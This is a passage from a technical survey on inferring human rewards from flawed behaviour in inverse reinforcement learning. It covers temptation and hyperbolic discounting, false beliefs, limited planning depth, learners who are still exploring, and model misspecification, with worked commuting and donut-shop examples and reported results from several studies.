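Kosoy expects a learner to recover the reward more or less perfectly only as the score goes to infinity, when the agent is already optimal and nobody can improve on its behaviour. At any finite score, errors in the inferred reward might cancel out whatever a better optimiser gains, so she considers giving the learner a further advantage over the person, such as faster hardware. She had also conjectured that the reward would be essentially unique in the ideal case, but commenters showed that this fails as stated because, for example, one can change the reward for whatever follows an action the agent never takes.

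### What remains possible with a known planner

The impossibility results apply to a learner that knows nothing about the planner except that simpler ones are more likely. If the learner knows the planner p, it can rule out every reward R except those for which p(R) equals the policy π. The planner and the policy together generally only narrow down the reward, although *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* assumes they are enough to deduce it. How far they narrow it down depends on the planner. The indifferent planner returns the same policy for every reward, so knowing it rules out none of them.

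A flawed planner can reveal more about its rewards than a perfect one. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations on a small grid with a hole and two sources of reward. A rational agent always goes around the hole towards the larger reward, whether or not the smaller one is worth anything. A short-sighted agent goes for the smaller reward whenever it is worth anything, so the learner can infer that this reward has some value. For all but one of the irrational planners simulated, the learner inferred rewards better at some settings than it did from the rational agent.

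## Humans who plan with limits or false beliefs

A learner rarely knows a person's planner exactly, but it can assume a type of planner with a few adjustable settings θ, such as how impatient the person is or what she believes about the roads, and infer these together with the reward:

P(R, θ | data) ∝ P(R) × P(θ) × the product, over all choices i, of P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R, θ).

The Boltzmann model also has this form, with β as θ, but the best action is the most probable one whatever the value of β. In the models below, some values of θ make a bad action the most probable. With these models, the learner can see a person make the same mistake every day without having to conclude that she wants to.

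### Temptation

Some people plan one thing and do another when the time comes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person offered $100 now takes it. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $110 is worth $3.44 and the $100 is worth $3.23, so she plans to wait for the $110, but on the 30th day she takes the $100. The usual discount factor γ can't produce this reversal because each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, however far away the reward is.

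In their main example, someone walks across a grid to find lunch. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop, and another branch of the donut chain is slightly closer to the start. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose donuts give 10 and then −8, the café gives 3 and then 3, and the discount rate k is 1. Without discounting, the café is worth 6 and the donuts 2. At the start, she is eight steps from the café and six from the donut shop on the way. With discounting, the café is worth 0.63 and the donuts 0.43, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts are worth 6 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 1.75, so she goes in for donuts.

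A "naive" planner doesn't foresee this, but a "sophisticated" one does and looks for another route. If a detour reaches the café in nine steps without passing the shop, the café is worth 0.57 by that route. The nearer donut branch, five steps away, is worth 0.52, so she takes the detour.

The likelihood is still a Boltzmann formula, but it uses the discounted values, which depend on what she expects to do later. The learner infers her rewards, k, β, her beliefs, and whether she is naive, is sophisticated, or does not discount at all.

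A simple preference for donuts or for the café doesn't explain the naive walk well. Someone who wanted donuts would have gone to the nearer branch, and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking. A model that treats mistakes as random noise therefore needs a lot of noise to explain the walk. If the learner models her as a naive planner, it can infer that she likes the café more than donuts, but not enough to resist them, so going into the shop was a mistake. The sophisticated walker's detour looks pointless if she is modeled as a perfect agent, but it is a sensible precaution against temptation.

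A learner that models time inconsistency can infer a preference that contradicts most of a person's choices. Evans and colleagues gave such a learner three walks by one woman, two ending at a donut shop and one at a café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A learner that didn't model time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

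Calling the donuts a mistake assumes that the undiscounted rewards are what she really wants. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, objects that with hyperbolic discounting, whether an intervention made someone better off depends on which moment's self one asks. He models a person as two lasting systems instead, a fast one with reward r₁ and a deliberate one with reward r₂. The deliberate system chooses the action a that maximises

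r₂(a) − ψ × (r₁(a\*) − r₁(a)),

where a\* is the fast system's favourite and ψ is the price of self-control. In his example, a donut is worth 1 to the fast system and −1 to the deliberate one, and a kale smoothie is worth 0 and 1. Kale scores 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so the person eats the donut if ψ is above 2.

For a snack to be eaten tomorrow, the threshold is 2γ₂/γ₁, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the two systems' discount factors. If these are 0.7 and 0.95, the threshold is 2.7, and someone with a ψ of 2.5 eats a donut today but orders kale for tomorrow. The learner infers both reward functions from such choices. If r₂ is what the person truly wants, a choice that is wrong under r₂ is a mistake. Peysakhovich states that condition as an assumption, which is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

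### False beliefs

Suppose a commuter avoids the fast road in the rain because she wrongly believes it floods. The fast road takes 20 minutes and the slow one 30, and a flooded fast road would take 60. She wants only to save time, and β is 0.2 per minute. If she knew the truth, she would take the slow road with probability 0.12. But if she thinks the fast road floods on half of all rainy mornings, she expects it to take 40 minutes and takes the slow road with probability 0.88. If she takes the slow road on ten rainy mornings, the likelihood of those choices is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ under true beliefs and 0.28 under her false one. All ten choices are mistakes, although each was the best one given what she believed.

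Evans and colleagues represent beliefs as probabilities that the person updates by Bayes' rule when she sees something new. In one version of the detour, she walks past a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The learner has to infer her belief and her preference together, because the walk is strong evidence that she likes noodles if she was confident the shop was open, but no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

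Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study people with false beliefs about what their own actions do. They use the soft version of the Boltzmann model, but replace the true transition probabilities with T, the ones the person believes in:

Q(s, a) = the average, over the situations s′ that the person expects to follow, of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′).

The method first fits T to a person's actions on tasks whose rewards are known. It then keeps T fixed and infers her reward on new tasks.

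One known task is not enough to infer T, the person's beliefs about what her actions do. If she is always trying to reach the same square, the belief that every action leads straight to it can explain whatever she does. With several target squares, the same T has to explain her actions towards all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T to outcomes that some available action could really produce, which helped when the person's beliefs were close to the truth.

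In a simulated grid world, ordinary IRL could not recover the rewards of a user with false beliefs, but IRL that used T, the fitted model of those beliefs, could. A method that inferred rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues note that their method can in principle work without known rewards, but that learning the right beliefs then usually becomes too difficult.

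Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game about using thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Nine landing sites served as the known tasks, and T could vary in seven physical settings, including engine power and game speed. The fitted T described a slower game than the real one. They then used it to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, the system worked out where this would have taken the craft in the slower game, and chose the action that came closest to that result in the real one. With this help, the players made significantly more successful landings and crashed less. Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

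It is less clear that the players believed the game was slower than it was. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly might play the same way. Without assistance, the players made only 18 actions a minute, and on average they mildly agreed that they understood the physics intuitively (4.58 out of 7). The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would help people with slow reactions as well as people with false beliefs.

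### Limited computation

A person may also know the rules and still not think far enough ahead. Suppose a chess player can either take a pawn, and lose his queen a few moves later, or make a quiet move worth 0. If a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, the capture scores +1 in a short search and −8 in a longer one. Using the −8 and with β at 1, the Boltzmann model gives the capture a probability of about one in 3,000. A player who stops searching before he sees the loss takes the pawn with probability 0.73.

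Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, build such limits into the likelihood. The person's planner is an algorithm that improves its answer step by step, and a hidden budget b determines how long it runs. Because the learner doesn't observe b, it averages over the possibilities:

P(a | s, R) = the sum, over all budgets b, of P(b) × P(a | s, R, b).

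The learner infers the person's search budgets along with their goals, and it counts a choice as a mistake if a longer search would have rejected it. It can therefore infer that a chess player who falls for the same deep trap in every game still wants to win. Models that treat mistakes as random noise could not explain such a consistent error. A limited search also predicts that the player will avoid shallower traps, which a general wish to lose his queen would not predict.

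*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a framework that covers most of these planners. The researcher chooses which of the planner's settings to fix as a standard of good behaviour and learns the rest from the data. In the paper's main example, a person maximises expected reward minus separate penalties for departing from a default way of acting, a default model of the world and a default way of updating beliefs.

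The first cost gives a simple model of habit. For a single decision, if c is the price of departing from the default, then

P(a) ∝ (the default probability of a) × exp(value of a / c).

If the default treats all actions equally, this is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/c. But suppose the commuter's default favours the slow road by 9 to 1. On a dry morning, the other road would save her ten minutes, which at a β of 0.2 reduces those odds to about 1.2 to 1. She therefore takes the slow road 55 per cent of the time, although she wants to save time. A learner given her default can count those drives as mistakes.

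If the learner also has to infer the default, it may again be unable to infer her reward. As c grows, her behaviour approaches the default whatever her reward is. If the learner assumes a high enough c and a default copied from her behaviour, it is in effect modelling her as Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner, and it can't tell from the data what she wants. The model is useful only if something restricts the default, such as a requirement that it be the same in many situations.

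### Planning depth that changes with the situation

People don't always look equally far ahead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that time pressure makes planning shallower and that large losses can stop people from exploring an option further. Its model therefore lets the depth of planning vary from moment to moment.

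It extends AIRL, a method that trains a policy to imitate people while a second network learns to tell its actions from theirs. The reward comes out of that second network. Kim and colleagues train several policies on one shared reward. Each adds up the reward explicitly over a fixed number of steps h and uses a learned estimate for everything later. Kim and colleagues compare this to models of human planning by van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), whom they also cite for evidence that planning depth differs between people. Another network, fitted afterwards, gives the probability of each depth in each situation:

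P(a | s) = the sum, over all depths h, of P(h | s) × πʰ(a | s).

Suppose inverse reinforcement learning models a person as planning only a few steps ahead. A choice that is best over those steps but bad in the long run then counts as a mistake caused by short foresight, and the inferred reward need not change to explain it.

### How well these models fit people

A perfect-agent model with no noise is easy to beat, because it assigns zero probability to any record that contains a mistake. A model that allows random mistakes is a harder baseline. Some studies also compare limited with unlimited planning. Kim and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Huys and colleagues, in which models that cut off the search explained people's choices better than one that planned to the end. Kim and colleagues also report that in the Google Maps work, planning ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well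 as planning without a limit.

Jacob and colleagues compared their budget-based method with Boltzmann models on three tasks: inferring destinations from routes, inferring intended meanings from what people said, and predicting moves in human chess games. Their method matched or outperformed the Boltzmann models on all three. The inferred budgets also correlated with the skill of the players and their partners and with the difficulty of the task, as one would expect if the budgets measured real limits on computation.

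Kim and colleagues tested their model on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving simulator. They held out 8 of the 40 road layouts and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing. In both tasks, people chose among five actions at each step. "Accuracy" below is how often the model's most probable action was the one the person took. "Loss" is the average negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

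| Model | Crossing: accuracy | Crossing: loss | Overtaking: accuracy | Overtaking: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL, unlimited planning | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Copying people without a reward | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |

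Standard AIRL already assumes a Boltzmann-type planner, which chooses noisily but has no limit on its planning, so these gains are not just over a model of a perfect agent. But the loss figures make the gains look larger than they are. Standard AIRL's loss on the crossing task is 15.67 because it gave very high probability to actions that people often didn't take. Setting β to zero would give all five actions equal probability and cut the loss to 1.61, almost as low as the full model's, without adding anything about how people plan.

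Accuracy is a fairer comparison, because making a policy more or less confident doesn't change its most probable action. On the crossing task, accuracy rose by 9.8 percentage points. Of these, 6.1 came from switching to a single limited planning depth, which also meant removing a shaping term from the reward. Letting the depth vary with the situation added only 3.0 points over a mixture with the same number of parameters. On the overtaking task, varying the depth this way added 4.3 of the 8.9 points gained.

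Copying people's behavior without inferring a reward predicted that behavior better than every reward-learning model did. On the overtaking task, a simple rule based on time to collision was as accurate as copying.

Evidence that the inferred depths reflect something real about people is mixed. On the crossing task, more anxious people varied their depth less (a correlation of −0.30), but this relationship weakened and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for their scores in the game. On the overtaking task, people with more motor impulsivity changed their depth more when near another car (a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment), but retraining the model gave rather different values for this change in depth.

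Evans and colleagues also tested whether people explain behaviour the way their model does. They told 120 people that the walker knew all the facts and had gone to the café before, then asked them to rate four explanations. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one.

Another 71 people received no such background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model also favoured those explanations. Temptation fits the naive walk only if the café is slightly better than the donuts, so the model gives it less probability than explanations that work for a wider range of rewards.

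In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, two of them to a donut shop. Of these, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. But the reported margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is also compatible with an even split. It suggests that people don't simply infer a preference from the most frequent choice. Since the walker was fictional, the experiments don't show how well the model predicts real choices. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement for evaluating such methods.

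### Why a better fit does not prove a better reward

Economists use the Boltzmann formula for people who make no mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that in dynamic discrete choice, each action's reward includes a random amount that the person knows and the researcher doesn't. For example, the commuter may want to stop at a bakery on the slow road one morning. If these random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, and she always picks the best action, her choices have exactly the probabilities of the soft Boltzmann model. A good fit therefore can't show whether she took the slow road by mistake or to visit the bakery.

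Structured models have the same problem, and on rainy mornings a preference can produce exactly the same choices as a false belief. If the commuter has true beliefs but enjoys the slow road in the rain as much as saving 20 minutes, the 30-minute drive counts as 10 minutes to her, compared with 20 on the fast road. She therefore takes the slow road with probability 0.88, the same as when she falsely believed in floods.

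In Peysakhovich's model, a limit on planning can look like a preference. If both systems discount the future equally, a planner that maximises the deliberate system's value plus ψ times the fast system's value behaves like a perfect agent with the reward r₂ + ψr₁. With ψ at 3, this agent values the donut at 2 and the kale at 1, so eating the donut is not a mistake. In this model, only differences in discounting, such as those that lead someone to order kale for tomorrow, can distinguish the limited planner from the perfect agent.

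Kim and colleagues' results show that a better fit may hardly change the inferred reward. On the crossing task, the rewards from their model and standard AIRL had an average correlation of about 0.75, compared with 0.80 between separate training runs of their model. On the overtaking task, the figures were 0.86 and 0.87. Most of the improvement in predicting people therefore seems to have come from the planner.

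Rawat and Rust give a general reason why behaviour cannot determine rewards, beliefs and discounting together. Suppose there are ten situations with two actions each. A policy then consists of ten numbers, one probability per situation. The reward function has 20 numbers, the person's beliefs about what follows each action have 180, and the discount factor is one more. Under the soft Boltzmann model, a policy determines only the differences between the actions' values in each situation, so many combinations of these 201 numbers fit the policy equally well.

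Researchers can make the problem solvable by making assumptions about some of the unknowns. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match how the world works. Under this assumption, the commuter cannot have a false belief about floods, so her slow drives must reflect a preference or noise. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods implicitly make the same assumption when they learn directly from recorded transitions without modelling how the world responds.

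Even when beliefs and the discount factor are known, inferring the reward requires a further assumption. A common one is to assume a value for the reward of one action in every situation. If that assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while giving wrong rewards and wrong predictions for a changed environment. Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that the discount factor can be inferred rather than fixed in advance, given rational expectations and certain restrictions on rewards. Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal both rewards and discount factors.

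Researchers can also fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. With this reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how players thought serve direction affected their chances. They attributed the players' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs.

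Known rewards play the same role in Reddy and colleagues' method. The rules set the players' goals in tennis and Lunar Lander, but no such rules exist for most of what people do. Rawat and Rust write that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether they fail to optimise or have irrational beliefs. Reddy and colleagues must also assume that a player's beliefs stay the same between the known tasks and the new ones, which is reasonable for someone with practice but not for someone still learning the game.

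## Humans who are still learning

Suppose two women have just moved to town, and each drives to work on ten mornings. The first takes the slow road five times and then the fast road five times. The second does the reverse. The noise models multiply the probabilities of the individual choices, so the order makes no difference, and five mornings on each road indicate no preference for either woman. But if both women were trying out the roads, the first probably prefers the fast road and the second the slow one.

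Several methods infer a reward from how an agent's behavior changes as it learns. A 2019 method by Jacq and colleagues, described in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020), assumes that an agent's later actions have higher value than its earlier ones. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees a series of policies and looks for a reward that explains every change from one to the next. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues estimate the policies from a few trajectories recorded at different points in training, then fit a neural network for the reward.

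An early choice that turns out badly isn't always a mistake. If a newcomer will make the same trip for years, her best plan may be to try the other road to find out how long it takes, even if it turns out to be ten minutes slower. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't account for this exploration will misclassify it as a mistake or as a preference for the slower road.

### Learning mistaken for noise

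The simplest model of a person who is still learning is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A person repeatedly chooses among the same few options. Each option's payout varies randomly around its own average, which she can learn only by trying it. Her regret is the expected payout from always choosing the best option, minus the expected payout from the options she chose.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated people choosing among four options that each pay 1 or 0. The inverse learner was given five choices but none of the payouts, and had to infer how often each option pays 1. Its score was the logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the true rates. A learner that ignores the choices scores 0.

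With the correct model of how the person learned, the inverse learner scored above 0 for all five learning strategies, ranging from 0.02 to 0.95. When it assumed that she already knew the best option and erred at random, every score was lower, and three fell below 0, meaning that the inverse learner would have done better to ignore her choices.

Random mistakes average out, but a learner's mistakes can reinforce themselves. If there is an accident on the fast road the first time a newcomer drives it, she may never try it again, and so never learn that it is usually faster. Chan and colleagues study this problem in an assistive bandit, where the person suggests an option each round and a robot that can't see the rewards decides which option they take. They prove that if the person always suggests the option that has given the best rewards so far, and the robot picks the one she has suggested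 most often, the pair can keep choosing the worse option forever.

One simulated learner usually takes the option that has given her the best rewards so far, but one time in ten she picks at random. A robot trained with the right model of her raised her total reward over 50 rounds by 2.13. A robot that assumed she already knew the best option lowered it by 3.95. Robots trained for other kinds of learner also lowered it, by between 0.11 and 2.20.

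### What a learner's choices can reveal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer under weaker assumptions about how the person learns. At each step, she takes an action and sees its reward. The observer sees only her actions and guesses her whole reward function. In the simplest version, she faces the same choice every time. R\* is her true reward function, R_t is the observer's guess at step t, and T is the number of steps.

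The analysis covers two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner has a total regret over T steps of at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. Her average regret per step therefore shrinks towards zero, but the definition doesn't restrict how she achieves this. The other kind chooses by the Boltzmann model, using her current estimates of the rewards, which converge to the true values. The sum of the largest errors in her estimates at each step also grows more slowly than T. She continues to make random errors even after she knows the rewards.

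The paper measures the predictor's error in three main ways. The most lenient is the reward an agent would lose by taking the best action under R_t instead of the best one under R\*. A stricter one is the relative entropy between the Boltzmann policies for R_t and R\*. The strictest is the largest error in the value of any action, after fixing the average reward so that adding a constant makes no difference. In the table, "possible" means that some predictor's total error grows more slowly than T.

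| What the guess should get right | No-regret learner | Learner who converges to a Boltzmann policy |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Open conjecture |
| The probability of each action | Impossible | Open conjecture |
| The value of each action | Impossible | Possible |

When the human is a no-regret learner, a very crude predictor finds the best action. It assigns a reward of 1 to the action she took last and 0 to every other action, so an agent that acts on its predictions copies her one step late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 1 on the first step, and on each later step it loses what she lost on the step before. Her total loss over T steps is at most f(T), so the agent's is at most 1 + f(T).

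This closely resembles Christiano's contrived reward. If the newcomer tries the slow road on Tuesday, the predictor infers that she wants only the slow road. When she takes the fast road on Wednesday, it infers that she wants only the fast one. It never determines whether she cares about time, yet an agent that follows it does almost as well as she does. Matching her behaviour well is therefore very weak evidence that the inferred reward is right.

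No predictor can recover the other values. Suppose a woman takes the fast road every morning from the first day. She has no regret whether the fast road is much better or the two roads are equally good. Her choices are the same in both cases, so each morning any guess about the other road's value is wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them.

Knowing the best action is enough to tell which of the human's choices were worse, though not how much worse. The predictor can also give one final answer, the action it has favoured most often. Here that is the action the human took most often, so the result is again the modal human policy. This works because a no-regret learner can't keep making the same serious mistake. A commuter who avoids the fast road in the rain for years because she wrongly believes it floods is not a no-regret learner. Assuming that she is one would treat her false belief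 as a preference, so the no-regret assumption is another normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

Researchers have made the same assumption about firms. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) mentions a 2015 analysis that inferred the utilities of bidders in online ad auctions by treating them as no-regret learners. An observer who can intervene can learn more. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) considers an observer who can pay no-regret agents and tries to learn their utility functions from how they act. If a payment is just enough to move a commuter to the slow road, the observer can tell how much she preferred the fast one.

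For the learner who converges to a Boltzmann policy, the successful predictor calculates how often she has made each choice and puts those frequencies into the formula for the log-policy reward. The resulting reward is correct in this case only because the model assumes that her long-run frequencies come from her true rewards and that the predictor is given β.

Suppose the fast road saves a newcomer 11 minutes and her β is 0.2 per minute, so that once she knows the roads she takes the slow one on a tenth of mornings. For the first 20 mornings she knows nothing and takes each road half the time. After 100 mornings she will have taken the slow road about 18 times, and the formula will estimate that the fast road saves 7.6 minutes. After 1,000 mornings the estimate will be 10.6. The formula weights every morning equally, so the error from her first 20 shrinks only as later choices accumulate.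 If the predictor had a record of when she finished learning, it could drop those 20 mornings and reach an estimate of about 11 minutes much sooner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error at step t is at most

(1/κ) × [(2/β) × √(2 log(2k(T − 1)/δ) / (t − 1)) + f(t − 1)/(t − 1)],

where k is the number of actions. The first term in the brackets comes from chance in her choices and the second from errors in her own estimates. Both shrink with time. But κ is the probability of her rarest action, either as observed so far or under her true rewards, whichever is smaller. If she would take some terrible road once in 1,000 mornings, the bound is at least 1,000 times the bracket. It also applies only once she has tried every action. With several situations, a similar average recovers the action values Q\* instead of the reward itself.

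Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that, with one repeated choice, some predictor can keep the total relative entropy to the order of β√(kT). With several situations, they expect β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of situations and actions. The proved bound already implies weaker versions of both conjectures, because a guess whose values are all nearly right also gives nearly the right probabilities and a nearly optimal action. The conjectured rates drop the factor 1/κ. As written, they also don't depend on how fast the person learns, which can't be right for the slowest learners the definition allows. Those learners' estimates can stay wrong for so long that no predictor could tell them from the true values.

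### Why a beginner can reveal more than an expert

A perfect expert in a bandit problem reveals only which option is best. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) show in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that someone who explores can also reveal how much worse the other options are, by how long she keeps trying them.

Take a person who tries every option in turn and drops one when its average payout falls behind the leader's by 2C, where

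C = √(2 log T / n)

and n is the number of times she has tried each option. When she drops an option, the gap must be about 2C, so the observer can calculate it without seeing a single payout. With 1,000 rounds and payouts between 0 and 1, an option she drops after 100 tries is worse than the best by about 0.74. One she drops after 400 tries is worse by about 0.37.

Guo and colleagues prove that for any method and any demonstrator, the error in an option's estimated value can't in general shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the expected number of times the demonstrator tries that option. The error in their own estimates shrinks at nearly this rate. So if a person rarely tries bad options, her choices give little information about how bad those options are.

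The calculation requires knowing her rule for dropping options. Another learner might try options at random for a fixed period and then commit to the one that paid best. Her average regret also goes to zero, but the length of her exploration doesn't depend on the payouts, so it can't be used to estimate the gaps between them.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the demonstrator currently believes instead of the true rewards. Their demonstrators choose an option more often the higher its estimated value μ, with an adjustment for the uncertainty σ of that estimate:

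P(a) = v((μ_a − c)/σ_a),

where v is an increasing function and c makes the probabilities add up to one. In this model, σ depends on how often she has tried each option and on what she assumed at the start, not on the payouts. An observer who knows her starting assumptions can therefore work backwards from her choice probabilities to the differences between her estimates.

Suppose v is the cumulative normal distribution, and a newcomer's uncertainty is 2 minutes for the fast road and 4 for the slow one. If she takes the fast road with probability 0.84, she believes it is about 6 minutes faster. If the probability is 0.999, the inferred difference is 18.5 minutes, and at 0.9999 it is 22.3. Once she has nearly stopped exploring, a tiny error in the estimated probability changes the inferred difference by minutes, so Petriconi and colleagues use only the rounds in which she is still exploring.

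Giles and Chan found small cases in which a learner reveals more about her preferences than a person who already knows the environment. In one, a person chooses between two actions that lead to an apple or a banana, and the fruit is random whichever action she takes. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so her choices reveal nothing about her taste. A learner who gets an apple is more likely to repeat the action if she prefers apples and to switch if she prefers bananas, so an observer who sees the fruit can infer her taste.

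They also used potential shaping to construct four reward functions under which a fixed Boltzmann demonstrator behaves identically. When the demonstrator was a learner with β at 5, the probability assigned to the true reward approached 1 over 500 trajectories. A learner isn't always more informative than a fixed demonstrator, though. On a 5 × 5 grid with 25 possible rewards, it could be more informative when β was 2 but was less informative when β was 10.

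When the inverse learner assumed that the demonstrator on this grid was not learning, its final probability for the true reward was barely above the 4 per cent it started with. It usually did much better with the right kind of learning model, even if a setting was somewhat wrong. Giles and Chan simulated all their demonstrators, and the inverse learner was given their starting estimates, which nobody knows for a real newcomer.

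The learner whose choices reveal the most is not necessarily the one who chooses best. One of Chan and colleagues' simulated people repeats an option that has just paid out and otherwise switches at random. Alone, she never stops choosing bad options. When she suggests options to a robot instead, each suggestion shows whether the last option paid out, so the robot can plan as if it had seen the payouts itself. Over 50 rounds, the pair's average regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy playing alone.

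### Noise and exploration in human choices

Psychologists have a standard model of how people learn from rewards. *Social aloofness is associated with non-social explore-exploit decisions* uses it for a task with changing payoffs. After each choice, the person moves her estimate Q of that option towards the reward r she received:

new Q = Q + η × (r − Q),

where η is her learning rate. She then chooses by the Boltzmann model. Suppose a commuter expects the fast road to take 20 minutes, and one morning it takes 60. With η at 0.3, she now expects 32 minutes, so the 30-minute slow road looks better the next day. An extended version of the model adds a tendency to repeat past choices whatever they paid, which acts like a habit.

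In a laboratory, researchers set the rewards, so they can count the worse choices directly. Participants in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* chose the option with the higher expected value 82 per cent of the time when the odds were stable and 73 per cent when they were volatile. These figures don't show how many of the lower-value choices were exploration.

Fitting β doesn't settle this either. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of how learning under uncertainty changes with age, notes that researchers have historically taken β to reflect exploration, but it may reflect decision noise, and the two are sometimes hard to tell apart. *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* notes that apparent noise may also come from imprecise learning or from a simple rule of thumb that the model leaves out.

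Imprecise learning matters in inverse reinforcement learning because one error can affect many later choices. Suppose a commuter takes the slower route five mornings in a row. If the algorithm assumes that she slips independently one morning in ten, the probability of five slips in a row is one in 100,000, so it will attribute her choices to a preference. But if she misjudged one drive and acted on the wrong estimate all week, a single error explains all five mornings.

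Experiments suggest that people's calculations are noisy, as well as their choices. *Noise in Cognition* describes a task in which people chose an answer by combining several uncertain cues. Noise that builds up in the calculation with each cue could explain almost all of their departures from an ideal observer, although deterministic but suboptimal calculations might explain some of them. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* estimated the noise in learning and the noise in choice separately. In one of its three conditions, people's choices were more variable than in the other two but their learning was more precise, so a single noise parameter β would combine two kinds of noise that changed in opposite directions.

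People's learning also has systematic faults. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, participants learned faster when payoffs changed more often, as they should, but the experiment found no overall adjustment to how noisy the payoffs were. A driver who learns too fast from noisy payoffs will abandon a good route after one unlucky trip.

The standard model may also be too simple. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* points out that the model compresses the past into a few running estimates, whereas single past events can disproportionately affect what people do, and the range of rewards they have seen also matters. Another approach is to fit a small neural network to the choices instead of writing down the learning rule. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* does this for six reward-learning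 tasks, three with people and three with animals.

Researchers can fit such networks to learning because they know the reward for each choice. With a commuter, the inverse learner has to infer the rewards. If it also has to infer a learning rule flexible enough to fit any history of choices, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns, because whatever her rewards are, some learning rule will fit her choices.

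## What a wrong model of human error does to the inferred reward

To infer anything, an inverse learner has to assume something definite about how people err, and people are too complicated for any such assumption to be exactly right. The learner's model is then misspecified, meaning that it leaves out the process that really produced the choices. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a framework that shows where the resulting error goes. Let g be the process that turns a person's true reward R\* into her behaviour, and let f be the learner's model of that process. With enough data, the learner arrives at a reward R_h for which

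f(R_h) = g(R\*).

The right-hand side is her behavior, which the learner cannot change. The learner also treats f as fixed, so it can only adjust R_h, and any error in f as a model of her planner becomes an error in the inferred reward.

### Actions the person could not take

In a post on inverse reinforcement learning with false models of people, Steinhardt and Evans give an example that involves no irrationality. If the learner's model wrongly treats an action as available to someone, the learner may infer that she strongly values not taking it.

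Suppose a woman walks to work every morning. The learner's map shows a bus that would save her 15 minutes, but the bus no longer stops in her street. With β at 0.2 per minute, someone who only wanted to save time would catch the bus on 95 per cent of mornings, so the probability of ten walks in a row is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. To give the ten walks an even chance, the learner would have to assume that she dislikes the bus as much as 28 extra minutes of travel. For 100 walks, it would have to assume 40 minutes, so more data makes the error worse. If the bus starts stopping in her street again, an assistant that relies on this reward won't mention it.

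Forgetting can cause the same problem. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who keeps forgetting his passwords and resetting them. A learner that assumes perfect recall might infer that he intends to reset them repeatedly.

### A procrastinator and a smoker

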